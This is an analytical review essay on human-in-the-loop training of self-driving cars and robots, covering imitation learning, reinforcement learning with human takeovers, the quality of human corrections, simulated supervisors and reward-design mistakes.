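# Human creativity, ethical judgement and emotional intelligence in training autonomous systems

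## The claim, and where people enter the training of an autonomous system

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is a family of methods for training software in which people supply labels, actions, ratings or designs while the system learns. Researchers apply it to self-driving cars, drones, underwater vehicles and other robots. Emami, Almeida and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* and make a case for it that recurs across the field. They argue that labelling data is expensive and that full autonomy is still hard to reach in cluttered, complicated situations, which people can cope with. Engineers should therefore bring people into the learning process and draw on their "creativity, ethical power, and emotional intelligence".

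An earlier version of the claim was more modest. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, wanted people to correct a driving program while it trained, arguing that humans show "strong robustness and adaptability" in complex driving. Muzahid, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Survey on Human-Vehicle Interactions and AI Collaboration for Optimal Decision-Making*, instead name adaptability, situational awareness and intuitive decision-making, while *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists expertise and intuition. Papers usually make the claim to motivate their work, sometimes with little support. For human intuition, Emami and colleagues cite a web article by the investment firm Two Sigma.

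None of this makes the claim false. But an expert's time is expensive, and a developer could spend the same money on computing, simulation or more recorded driving, so it is worth knowing what the expert's work adds to the training.

### How a driving policy learns

Suppose a car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane on a two-way street. The car's driving program takes in camera images, speed and route, and outputs steering and acceleration. The learned rule that maps these inputs to outputs is the *policy*. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, where the state is the information the program has about the scene at that moment.

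*Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy people. Engineers record many drivers passing stopped vans, then adjust the policy until it is likely to take the actions those drivers took, so nobody has to define good driving.

*Reinforcement learning* proceeds by trial and error, usually in simulation. The simulated car repeatedly tries to get past the van, a *reward function* scores what happens, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned more reward. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo and Google, used a reward function with only two terms. The first is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and negative when it gets closer, so passing the van at 40 centimetres brings a penalty of 0.6. The second works the same way for the edge of the road, with a maximum penalty of 2. A car that stays behind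 the van forever receives no penalty, which illustrates a general problem with reinforcement learning. The study calls reward design an open problem and warns that a policy trained on reward alone may be technically safe but drive unnaturally or make little progress.

Imitation has a different weakness, *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data. The policy can cause it through its own small errors. If it steers 20 centimetres closer to the van than the recorded drivers did, the cameras show a view that few recordings contain, so the next action is a worse guess and the errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues count this as one of two built-in problems of imitation, the other being that a copy can hardly outdo the drivers it copies. Distribution shift can also come from unusual events on the road. If the van's rear door swings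 open and a sofa slides out, almost no recordings show what a driver does then.

Lu and colleagues combined the two methods by training a policy to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

The first part is the expected sum of the reward R over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The second part measures how likely the policy is to choose the recorded human actions, and λ sets its weight. Both parts guide the policy when an ordinary van has stopped ahead, but when there is a sofa in the road, there are few recorded human actions to copy, so the policy depends mostly on the reward.

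### People along the pipeline

People can contribute at every stage from the first recording to the finished product, and their input varies a good deal between stages.

People first enter the training of an autonomous system at data collection. They drive many of the cars that make the recordings, and they decide which recordings deserve attention. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult scenes. Automatic filters, built from hand-written rules and a language model that can process images, cut the logs to 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then made the final selection, keeping about 30 per cent of those miles, roughly 2,000, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

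Next, people label the data, marking where the pedestrian is, what type of vehicle is ahead, and whether a scene ended in a near miss. Much of this work is routine. Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, describe how developers assign such work to online crowd workers and combine their answers, giving more weight to the more reliable workers.

*Active learning*, or selective labelling, reduces the number of these labels that engineers need. They train a model on labelled examples and run it over a large unlabelled collection. A formula called the acquisition function then selects the examples on which the model is most uncertain. If the model gives the open-doored van a 51 per cent chance of being a vehicle and 49 per cent of being part of a building, that image goes to a person, while an image classified at 99 per cent does not. The person's answers join the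 training data and the cycle repeats. Emami and colleagues note that developers label in batches because retraining after every answer costs too much. They also advise developers of self-driving cars to set the uncertainty threshold for consulting a person very low, since a small labelling error can lead to an accident. Plain uncertainty sampling never sends a person the scenes that the model misreads with high confidence.

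People also design what the policy learns from. They write the reward function, or they extend it with terms of their own, which goes by the name of *reward shaping*. They can also dispense with the formula and give *preference ratings*. In one drone project that Emami and colleagues survey, a person looks at pairs of flights and picks the better one, and the algorithm works from those choices alone. In another, a person switches the drone between several reward functions as its surroundings change. Designers can order the training tasks into a *curriculum* as well, with an empty street first, then the stopped van, then the van with oncoming traffic. (Whether easy-to-hard is the right order is unsettled. Hard example mining, a rival method, concentrates on the examples the model gets most wrong.)

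A person can watch and step in during training itself. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) sorts human input at this stage into evaluation, demonstration and intervention. Intervention means a *takeover*. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, the participant turns the steering wheel to override the policy's steering, and the algorithm stores the correction and trains on it. *HAIM-DRL* criticizes purely evaluative roles because someone who only grades finished attempts cannot stop a dangerous one. This objection is strongest on real roads, since a simulator can be restarted after a crash.

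Someone then has to test the trained policy, and human judgement is better suited to this than distance formulas. A common measure is the distance between the policy's planned path and the path the recorded vehicle took, but a driver may have several good ways around an obstacle. Xu and colleagues therefore had expert labellers rate three possible five-second paths for a critical moment on a scale from 0 to 10, and they score a policy by how closely its path matches the ratings. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of rare scenes from south-west Germany that includes experts' reasoning, so testers can check whether a model's actions fit the reasoning it outputs.

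In deployment, a driver on board may take over, or a worker elsewhere may give *remote assistance*, which is advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Such help gets the car past this van, but the policy learns from it only if the record is added to the training data. Otherwise, the same car may get stuck behind another van tomorrow. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) and *Improving While Deployed* (2026) both train driving models on takeovers. The latter's subtitle describes the takeover data as imperfect, a useful reminder that human corrections are not always right.

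The phrase "human in the loop" obscures this difference between helping and teaching, as well as who is in charge. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, reserve it for systems in which the AI makes the decisions and people supply corrections or knowledge. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person decides and the software assists, and they want developers to judge these by what the person and the software achieve together. The argument about creativity, ethical judgement and emotional intelligence concerns systems in which the AI decides, where the policy has to retain what people contributed and then act without them.

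### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case for human input runs like this:

1. Learned systems fail in scenes that their training data cover thinly.
2. People handle such scenes, and they do so through adaptability, creativity, ethical judgement and emotional intelligence.
3. Those capacities can pass into the system through labels, takeovers, ratings or design.
4. The system that results is better than the one the same effort would have bought otherwise.

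The evidence for premise 1 is good. Lu and colleagues trained policies on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and sorted the test segments by difficulty. A failure meant that the car hit something or left the road. Every method failed more often as the segments got harder, and the failure rate rose fastest for policies trained by imitation alone. The team used difficulty as a proxy for rarity because they had no direct way to measure how unusual a scene was, and the other road users were replayed recordings that could not react to the car. Neither limitation seems likely to reverse the finding.

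Premise 2 makes two claims, and the second does not follow from the first. Most drivers would probably get around the sofa, but quick reflexes and twenty years of practice could explain that as well as creativity could. People also don't reliably perform well in such moments. Lu and colleagues remark that human driving data from complex interactions may be scarce and sub-optimal.

Premise 3 is the part of the argument most open to challenge. A policy learns from the record a person leaves, which can contain very little information. To sort their segments by difficulty, Lu and colleagues trained a separate model on about 85,600 human labels, 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative. Each label gave the training algorithm only a yes or a no, however much insight the labeller brought to the scene. A takeover conveys more of the person's insight because it shows how they steered, though not why. Design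 choices such as a reward function may convey the most, because they apply to every scene the policy trains on, including scenes the designer never thought of.

Premise 4 requires a comparison that is easy to leave out, between a policy trained with human help and one given an equal budget of some other kind, such as more recorded driving, more simulation, a better reward function, or *self-play*, in which copies of a policy learn by interacting with one another without human data. Beating a policy that was simply trained without the human help is not enough. In Lu and colleagues' main result, adding a two-term reward to imitation reduced failures on the hardest scenes by more than 38 per cent with no further human demonstrations, which is evidence for the reward formula. But the combined method also beat reinforcement learning without demonstrations by about 40 per cent, so the recorded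 human driving helped too. Every method did best when it trained on only the hardest tenth of the segments, so the choice of data also mattered.

### Faster, better, or aimed at something else

"Better" in premise 4 can mean several things, and papers in this field often slide between them.

Human input may make *learning faster*. The policy gets past the van reliably after a thousand attempts instead of ten thousand, and after that the person's input adds nothing more. This saves real money, but a developer with enough computing power could train for longer instead. Wu and colleagues' method partly reflects this, since it gives human corrections less weight as training goes on and the policy matures. In their experiments with 40 participants, they report gains in both efficiency and performance. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (2021), by an unrelated team, Wu, Xiao and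 colleagues, describes the purpose of the whole approach as training an accurate model at minimum cost. That goal covers speed and accuracy but leaves open what the model ought to be accurate at.

Or human input may raise *final performance*, meaning that the policy trained with it ends up with fewer failures however long both policies train. An experimenter can show this only by training both until they stop improving.

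The remaining possibility is a *better-chosen goal*. Lu and colleagues' reward is zero at 1.1 metres from the van, whether the car passes at a crawl or at 60 kilometres an hour. Someone who objects to the higher speed because the van's driver may be about to step out, or because it would frighten anyone standing there, is asking for a different goal. Ordinary measurements can miss the improvement from a better goal or even count it as a loss. For example, the same study measures how far the car gets along its route compared with the human driver, and a policy that slows down for the van does worse on that measure. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in an existing score that heavily penalises a car for leaving the road, although putting two wheels on the verge is sometimes the right way out of an emergency.

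The distinction matters because the capacities in the claim would not all have the same effect. Adaptability, if it transfers, should show up in speed or final performance. Ethical judgement and emotional intelligence bear mostly on the goal, so a study that reports only collision rates is poorly suited to detecting them. Creativity could plausibly help with speed, final performance or the goal.

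### What the 2024 review covers

Emami and colleagues mention creativity and emotional intelligence only in the abstract and introduction of their review. They survey curricula, reward shaping, injected actions (their term for takeovers during training), interactive learning (in which a trainer gives rewards or guidance as the system learns) and selective labelling. The results they collect concern success rates, training time, obstacle avoidance and labelling cost, and do not show whether anyone's creativity or emotional intelligence contributed.

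The human role is hard to find in parts of the review. Its abstract describes human experts leading the model from simple tasks to difficult ones, but four of the six driving and drone-swarm studies in its comparison of curriculum methods generate or adjust the curriculum automatically. One of the four did so specifically to spare people the work of building it by hand.

Ethics gets fuller coverage, in its own section, but most of the vehicle designs described there encode it as a formula, a ranking of rules or a setting the passenger chooses. One exception, a model by Kim and colleagues, learns how to weigh the features of each case from people's judgements about a range of dilemmas. Emami and colleagues say people in the loop would add self-recognition (the system's grasp of its own state, limits and role) and scene recognition (reading the surroundings correctly). A car needs both to act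 well, but it could identify every person on the street correctly and still have no basis for deciding whom to put at risk.

The review acknowledges that human input has weaknesses. Active learning assumes that annotators label correctly, but Emami and colleagues point out that annotators get tired and distracted, and that some examples are hard for people as well as for models. Using several annotators per example helps, but someone must then decide whom to believe. These problems are most serious in the unclear cases, which active learning deliberately sends to people and where the argument most depends on them. Supervisors also get tired. Wu and colleagues describe long periods of guidance as exhausting, and *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) lists the burden of continuous oversight among the obstacles to large-scale use.

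Emami and colleagues also warn that people bring their biases into training, and they ask how developers can keep subjective judgement from skewing the model. This aim is in some tension with their review's opening claim, because ethical judgement and emotional intelligence are at least partly subjective, and a procedure that filters out everything subjective may remove them too. Natarajan and colleagues add that some people may give bad advice on purpose, which requires the system's designers to estimate how far they can trust each adviser.

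The last caveat concerns *simulated humans*, programs that stand in for people during an experiment. Emami and colleagues recommend these programs because they are consistent and faster to train with than real participants, and expect them to reduce bias as well. But they concede that simulated humans do not behave like actual ones and that results can differ between the two. Simulated humans also pose a further problem for the claim about human capacities, because a scripted driver that brakes at a set distance from the van has no creativity or emotional intelligence to pass on. If a policy improves as much under its corrections as under a person's, something other than those capacities must be causing the improvement.

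## Adaptability and learning from human takeovers

Adaptability here means the ability to act well in a new situation. An observer could mistake driving skill or general knowledge for it. Driving skill is practised control, such as passing a stopped van without clipping its mirror. General knowledge includes facts that have little to do with driving, for instance that sofas are heavy and that somebody is usually working around an open van. A driver who meets a sofa in the road draws on both, and adaptability is whatever lets them combine the two into a sensible action that nobody taught them.

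Varying how well a driver knows the scene might separate adaptability from skill, which watching one driver cope will not do. If a person's corrections are about as useful when they first encounter a scene as after half an hour of practice, adaptability is a fair explanation. If the corrections get much better with practice, a good part of their value comes from skill.

Human takeovers are the most likely way for a policy to learn adaptability, because the person acts in the same situation that the policy is handling badly. *HAIM-DRL* argues for takeovers on safety grounds. There is also an older argument for them, from imitation learning, that does not depend on adaptability.

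### Why copied policies drift

Some simple arithmetic shows how fast distribution shift can ruin a copied policy. Let e be the chance that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in the scenes its human drivers recorded, and let T be the number of steps. Then assume the worst: a single mistake carries the car into scenes that the recordings do not cover, and there it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 costs T wrong steps, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most e, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

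e · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e · T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of the length of the drive. The usual statement of the bound rounds it up to e · T².

If e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound e · T² is 100 mistakes, which is uninformative because there are only 100 steps. The sum above gives 50.5, and an exact calculation of the same worst case gives about 37. The simulator that Wu and colleagues used for training ran at 20 decisions a second, so 100 steps is five seconds of driving. A policy that errs once in a hundred steps could therefore spend more than a third of a five-second drive making mistakes.

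The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. Engineers train a first policy on recordings and let it drive. An expert then gives the right action for each scene the policy reached, including those it reached by mistake. The engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat. Because the data now cover the scenes the policy itself reaches, a mistake leads to roughly one wrong step instead of affecting the rest of the drive. The bound falls to e · T, which in the example is one wrong step in a hundred. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, likewise credits interactive learning with cutting the growth of error from quadratic to linear.

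The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. In the linear bound, e is the error rate in the scenes the learner visits, which are more unusual than the recorded ones. If that rate is 0.05, the bound is five wrong steps. The linear bound also requires mistakes to be recoverable, so that an expert who took over immediately after one could get back on course with few further errors. A car that has driven off a mountain road does not meet this condition, whatever the training data contain.

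The expert needs only ordinary skill to know how to steer when the car is 20 centimetres too close to the van, and a competent driving program could supply the same answers. DAgger therefore explains why a correction can be more useful than another minute of routine recording, but it gives no reason to think that the correction has to come from a person.

### Takeovers inside reinforcement learning

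Wu and colleagues' method, Hug-DRL, builds human takeovers into reinforcement learning. It starts from an *actor-critic* algorithm, which trains two kinds of network together. The actor, μ(s), is the policy that turns a scene s into a steering angle. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward the car will collect from now on if it takes action a in scene s. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high critic estimates, so the actor can improve only as fast as the critic does. Early in training, the critic has been trained on little except crashes, so an unguided learner improves slowly at first.

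Human input enters at the control switch:

a = I · a_human + (1 − I) · a_policy

Here I is 1 while the person steers and 0 otherwise. Turning the wheel by more than five degrees sets I to 1, and it returns to 0 once the wheel has not moved for 0.2 seconds. The person gets full control, with no blending of the two commands.

The computer then stores the scene, the action, the reward, the next scene and the value of I, and the critic trains on whichever action the car actually took. In human-guided scenes Hug-DRL also changes what the actor minimises, to

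−Q(s, a) + ω · (a_human − μ(s))²

The first part favours actions with a high estimated value. The second is the imitation term, which grows with the gap between the person's steering and the policy's. Without the imitation term, a takeover trains the critic but affects the actor only indirectly.

The weight ω determines how much the imitation term counts. For a single stored correction it works out as

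ω = λᵏ · (max[exp(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, μ(s))), 1] − 1)

The number λ is slightly below 1 and k counts the training episodes so far, so λᵏ shrinks as training goes on. The difference between the two Q values is the advantage of the person's action over the policy's own. If λ is 0.99, the episode is number 100 and the advantage is 0.5, then λᵏ is about 0.37, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, and the weight is 0.37 × (1.65 − 1), or about 0.24. If the advantage is −0.5, the exponential is about 0.61, the maximum returns 1, and the weight is zero, so the policy does not copy the correction. By episode 500, where training ended in the main experiment, a correction with an advantage of 0.5 would have a weight of about 0.004.

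(The formula as Wu and colleagues print it takes the largest exponential over all stored transitions. Read literally, that would give every correction the weight earned by the best one. Their description, that the policy learns only from good guidance, fits the version for a single correction.)

This filter can discard corrections that reflect the human capacities in question. The critic learned its values from the reward function, which in this study penalised closeness to the road edge or the vehicle ahead, jerky steering and failure. A correction made for any other reason, such as leaving room for a nervous cyclist, gets a weight of zero unless it also scores well on those terms. The critic's estimates are also least reliable in scenes that were rare in its training data, which are where human adaptability is supposed to matter.

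The policy's input is also narrow. Participants watched an ordinary forward camera view, while the policy received a grid of 45 by 80 pixels with a category code in each. If a participant swerved because a pedestrian was looking at her phone, the policy's input would not distinguish that pedestrian from one watching the road. The policy controlled only the steering, and participants corrected it only with the wheel, so a driver whose instinct was to brake could not teach it to do so.

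### What the simulator experiments found

The training scene was a two-lane road with three other vehicles to overtake and two pedestrians who might cross. Wu and colleagues divided their 40 participants among several experiments, and ten took part in the main comparison. These ten held driving licences and had practised in the simulator for 30 minutes. Each trained Hug-DRL and two rival methods without knowing which was which, and the researchers ran the unguided learner ten times without a participant.

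| Method | Use of takeovers | Final training reward against unguided | Success in unseen scenes | Reward after guidance stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | Critic, plus imitation with a changing weight | +31.9% | 100% | 0.92 |
| IA-RL | Critic, plus imitation with a fixed weight | +14.2% | 65.3% | 0.76 |
| HI-RL | Critic only | +7.1% | 76.9% | 0.19 |
| Unguided | None | – | 84.6% | – |

The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 15 people fine-tuned policies that could already drive. They could correct the policy for ten episodes, then had to let it drive without intervention for twenty. During the correction phase, all three methods earned about the same reward, between 1.02 and 1.06. Once the corrections stopped, the policy trained with HI-RL lost most of the improvement. Its critic had learned to assign high value to the human actions, but its actor still behaved much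 as it had before. The results varied a lot between participants, especially for HI-RL, but they clearly show that human corrections can improve a car's driving without teaching the policy very much.

People did not need to supervise all the time. In the intermittent mode, they could step in during only 30 of every 100 episodes, and the monitors were off for the rest. They steered for 15 per cent of the steps, compared with 25 per cent under continuous supervision, and rated the workload at 1.9 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The final policies performed about equally well in both modes.

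The 31.9 per cent only partly measures the value of human input, because Wu and colleagues initialised all the policies, including the unguided learner's, with supervised learning (training on examples of correct actions). They do not say whose driving supplied the examples. If people supplied them, the experiment compares a policy trained on human data with one trained on more human data. In a smaller test with Hug-DRL, leaving out this initial training lowered the average training reward from −0.53 to −0.64. That drop of 0.11 is as large as the gap between Hug-DRL and the unguided learner in the main comparison, where the averages were −0.488 and −0.597.

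The average rewards cover the entire session, including the stretches that a person drove, so some of the apparent gain could come from good human driving rather than from what the policy learned. In the intermittent mode, the human-guided sections averaged 0.07 and the others −0.42. A supplementary analysis of only the unguided sections mostly resolves this concern. Hug-DRL still clearly outperformed the unguided learner there, whether or not its supervisors had practised.

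The unseen scenes come closest to a test of adaptability, though they test the policy's adaptability rather than the person's. Two of the three guided methods did worse there than the unguided learner. Wu and colleagues suggest that undesirable human actions disturbed the training and made the policies less robust. The percentages are consistent with 26 runs per method, which would make Hug-DRL's lead over the unguided learner four runs. One of the five test scenes was also an empty road. The result favours Hug-DRL, but it also shows that takeovers can make a policy worse when the algorithm handles them badly.

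### Whether the supervisor's skill matters

Wu and colleagues conclude that Hug-DRL's supervisors need only "perform normally with common sense", though their evidence does not fully support this. If correct, the conclusion would support the argument about adaptability, because it suggests that people can make useful corrections without training in the task.

Wu and colleagues compared the ten practised participants with ten newcomers who went straight into the experiment. Policies trained by the practised group averaged a reward of −0.21, and those trained by the newcomers averaged −0.48. They reported no significant difference, as the p-value of 0.11 was above the usual threshold of 0.05. But with only ten people in each group, this result does not show that the groups were alike. The gap of 0.27 between their averages is more than twice the gap between Hug-DRL and no guidance in the main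 comparison.

The choice of test matters here too. The p-value of 0.11 comes from ranking all 30 training runs, including the unguided ones, and comparing the groups' average ranks, which ignores the size of the differences. An ordinary t-test on the same means and standard deviations (0.14 and 0.17) gives t = 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.001. This p-value is approximate because the t-test assumes roughly bell-shaped data, but it strongly suggests that practice had an effect.

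The two groups differed in other ways. Everyone in the practised group had a licence, compared with half of the newcomers, and its members were the same ten people who took part in the main comparison. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between newcomers with and without a licence, but each of these subgroups had only five people.

The newcomers did beat the unguided learner (p = 0.013). This shows that people with no practice in the scene can help, which is some evidence for adaptability. Practised people probably help more, but they had practised in this particular scene. By the test proposed at the start of this section, a good part of what Hug-DRL learned from people looks like skill.

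### Newer ways to use a takeover

Studies from 2025 and 2026 try to get more out of each correction. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the program predicts the car's path once a second, assuming the car holds its current action, and draws the path on the screen as a row of dots. The supervisor therefore does not have to guess where the car is heading, and takes over if the dots run into another car.

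The program then stretches the correction forwards in time. It assumes that the person would prefer the same correction to the policy's action not only now but also in the next few predicted scenes, and it stores one preference pair for each. For every pair the policy minimises

−log σ(β · [log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)])

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the policy's, β is a small constant (0.1 here) and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour a⁺. A second term has the policy copy the person's actions in the scenes where they really took over.

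How far ahead can one correction reach? Nobody knows what the person would have done in a scene that never happened, and the further off it is, the worse the guess. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy's performance and the human's is at most of the order

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The term ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how often the borrowed corrections are wrong, and δ_dist measures how far the training scenes differ from those the policy visits. Applying a correction further ahead lowers δ_dist but raises δ_pref. In the driving simulator, applying corrections four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best, and success fell beyond that because a correction for a moving car quickly goes out of date.

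Five students with driving licences and gaming experience trained the policies, and a full training session took 12 minutes. After 10,000 steps, of which people drove 2,900, the policies completed 76 per cent of the test drives. The best rival method completed 46 per cent and needed 4,900 human steps. A policy trained only to copy 20,000 recorded human steps never finished a drive, which is consistent with the calculation of how drift builds up. The students themselves succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

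In a follow-up test, Cai and colleagues replaced the preferred actions in the stored pairs with random ones, and success dropped from 81 to 45 per cent. Although a program stood in for the person, the result suggests that the content of the correction matters, not just the fact that someone objected. It also seems to conflict with the view of Wu and colleagues that a policy trains well even on undesirable human actions.

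*From Learning to Mastery* describes H-DSAC, a method that needs no reward function. At each takeover, it assigns +1 to the action the person chose and −1 to the action the person overrode. The critic extends these values to other scenes by *temporal-difference learning*, which calculates each scene's value from that of the next scene. With a discount of 0.9, and ignoring a term that encourages varied actions, a scene one step before a +1 gets 0.9 and a scene five steps before it gets 0.59. The critic estimates a spread of possible values as well as an average, to represent uncertainty.

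In Hug-DRL, the engineers' reward function determines which corrections count. In H-DSAC, the person's choices define what is good, so a correction made out of consideration for a cyclist counts in full, but so does a clumsy one, because nothing checks the corrections.

H-DSAC trained first in a simulator, where supervisors intervened with a steering wheel, and then on a real unmanned ground vehicle. Its developers report that it learned to drive the real vehicle safely and within a practical amount of time. Learning on a physical vehicle is a real step beyond the simulator studies, but the reported result covers only basic driving and doesn't show how the vehicle would deal with the sofa.

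Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, apply corrections to policies that use large pretrained models. Human drivers took over with a keyboard in a simulator that covered eight towns and 16 combinations of weather and light. A small network learned from these takeovers to output both a human-like action and P, the probability that a person would want to take over. The car then drives with a mixture:

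action = P · (human-like action) + (1 − P) · (original action)

In one recorded example, the original policy steered at −0.16 and the person at −0.34. If P is 0.5, the car steers at the average, −0.25. Mixing is smooth, but it can fail when there are two good ways to steer. If the original policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the person would pass it on the right, averaging them steers the car straight at it.

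Shi and colleagues report that, after correction, three existing policies committed fewer traffic violations and their driving scores rose by 47, 32 and 32 per cent. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. These gains are relative to the uncorrected policies, so they alone do not separate the effect of takeovers from that of more training data of any kind. The corrected scenes were also not especially unusual. The original policies handled most straight roads well, so people intervened mainly at junctions and in turns. Human corrections were therefore so scarce relative to the rest of the data that Shi and colleagues had to enlarge the set of corrections artificially.

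### How good the corrections are

Most of these methods rely on the person's corrections being right. Cai and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured whether this assumption holds.

Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three pick-and-place tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 sessions produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To judge these steps, the team trained a strong reference policy for each task and a value function that estimates how quickly the robot can reach the goal from any position.

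People intervened after the robot had stalled or slipped back for a while, rather than at the moment it made a bad move. The robot's single actions just before a takeover were about as good, according to the reference values, as those at other times, but its progress over a longer stretch was worse.

The participants' corrections were only moderately good. The human action was better than the robot's own in 51.8 per cent of cases for the weakest participant and 69.9 per cent for the strongest. After a human action during a takeover, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations of the same tasks. In 30.1 per cent of the takeover segments, the robot ended up further from the goal than before.

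Several caveats apply to this result. The reference values measure speed, so a slower but gentler grasp counts as a mistake. Some disagreements were differences of strategy, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grip it from the right. A 3D mouse is also a poor substitute for a hand, whereas drivers have years of practice with a steering wheel, so their corrections may well be better. Drivers also have to intervene earlier. A robot arm can stall for several seconds without harm, but a driver who waits until the car stops making progress may be too late to prevent a crash.

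Even so, the study weakens premise 2 of the argument for human input, that people handle the difficult scenes. The participants knew the tasks and the equipment and only had to do better than a robot that was visibly stuck, but a large minority of their actions were no improvement.

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a learner should treat corrections as hints about where to explore rather than as answers to copy. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus reward for actions taken during a takeover. A single critic would spread that bonus back to the moments before the takeover, rewarding the behaviour that made the person step in. They therefore train two critics. One learns only from the real reward. The other adds the bonus but uses the first critic's estimate of future reward, so the bonus doesn't spread to earlier actions. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus fades and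 the real reward guides learning.

In their tests, Q-OIL succeeded more often than methods that copied the corrections directly, in simulation with four human supervisors and on a physical arm with one supervisor. H-DSAC also spreads the value of human actions backwards, so it may have the same risk, although its −1 labels should offset some of that risk.

### Simulated humans

A simulated human that supervises a learner needs rules for when to take over and what to do once it has control. Both rules contain assumptions about people, and an algorithm that suits those assumptions will look better in simulation than it would with real people.

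Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by ranking six learning algorithms four times, once with real supervisors and once with each of three simulated ones. The simulated supervisors all corrected the robot using a half-trained policy that succeeded 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and differed only in when they took over. One took over at random, about as often as people do. Another took over whenever the robot's current action was clearly worse than the best one. The third followed the pattern in the human data and became more likely to take over when progress over the last several steps fell below a threshold.

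Only the progress rule ranked the six algorithms in the same order as the real supervisors did. The rule based on single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger that copies what people do during takeovers, probably because it corrects the robot exactly where its action is wrong, which is ideal for copying. Real people take over later, when the robot is already stuck, and correct it imperfectly. Random takeovers favoured yet another algorithm, which simply adds human actions to its store of experience. A team that relied on either of these two rules could have chosen the wrong algorithm and found out only when real people began to use it.

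The perfect match is limited evidence because it rests on six algorithms, two tasks and four supervisors, and the team had tuned the progress rule on human data from the same family of tasks. The rule also predicts individual takeovers poorly. In new data, 17.5 per cent of its predictions were right, compared with 11.4 per cent for the rule based on single actions and 8.4 per cent for random timing.

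The driving results of Cai and colleagues give more support for using simulated humans. They ran their comparison once with the five students and once with a neural network that took over when the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. The seven interactive methods ranked in nearly the same order both times, with only fifth and sixth place swapped. Perhaps it helped that this rule is also based on a stretch of time instead of a single action.

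The network was about as good a teacher as the students. Policies trained under it with the predictive method reached 80 per cent success after 6,000 steps, against 76 per cent after 10,000 steps with people. The network had no general knowledge and gained its skill from 20 million steps of practice in the simulator. For these driving tasks, then, a trained program could contribute whatever the students contributed through their takeovers. The tasks were fairly standard, with heavy traffic and obstacles, so the comparison does not show whether people would be better teachers in stranger scenes.

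The simulated runs underestimated the amount of human work. In the four rival methods that let the supervisor decide when to take over, the network took over for 25 to 39 per cent of the steps, while the students took over for 49 to 69 per cent. A developer who used the simulated runs to budget for supervisors in these methods would have hired about half as many as needed. In the two methods where the learning program decides when to ask for help, the figures hardly differed.

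## Creativity in designing rewards, curricula and test scenes

People have more time to be creative when they write reward functions, order training tasks and make up test scenes than when they take the wheel as supervisors and have a second or two to act.

Psychologists usually define creativity as producing something both new and useful. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas that people rarely put together. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) when they proposed scoring a self-driving car in money, which would put a dented door and a late arrival on one scale. *Exploratory* creativity finds untried possibilities within accepted rules, such as a new term in a reward function that is still a weighted sum. *Transformational* creativity changes the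 rules, as researchers arguably did when they replaced the reward formula with preference ratings.

Novelty alone is easy to produce. A reinforcement learner that picks at random among three steering commands has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to make 100 decisions in a row. Almost every sequence it tries is new, and almost all of them end with the car hitting the van or going into the ditch. Expertise can produce useful designs that are not new. An engineer who adds the usual penalty for touching the road edge, for example, is following standard practice. A human design that works may therefore owe its success to expertise or many attempts rather than creativity.

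### A reward that prefers a crash

Suppose an engineer wants the car to get past the van quickly, and sets a penalty of 0.1 for every time step and 10 for a crash. The crash penalty is a hundred times the penalty for one time step, but the training algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole trip. A safe trip of 200 steps scores −20, while a car that crashes on its first step scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, so training pushes the policy towards crashing at once.

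Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts making this kind of error. The experts typically judged how good each action was in its situation, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards.

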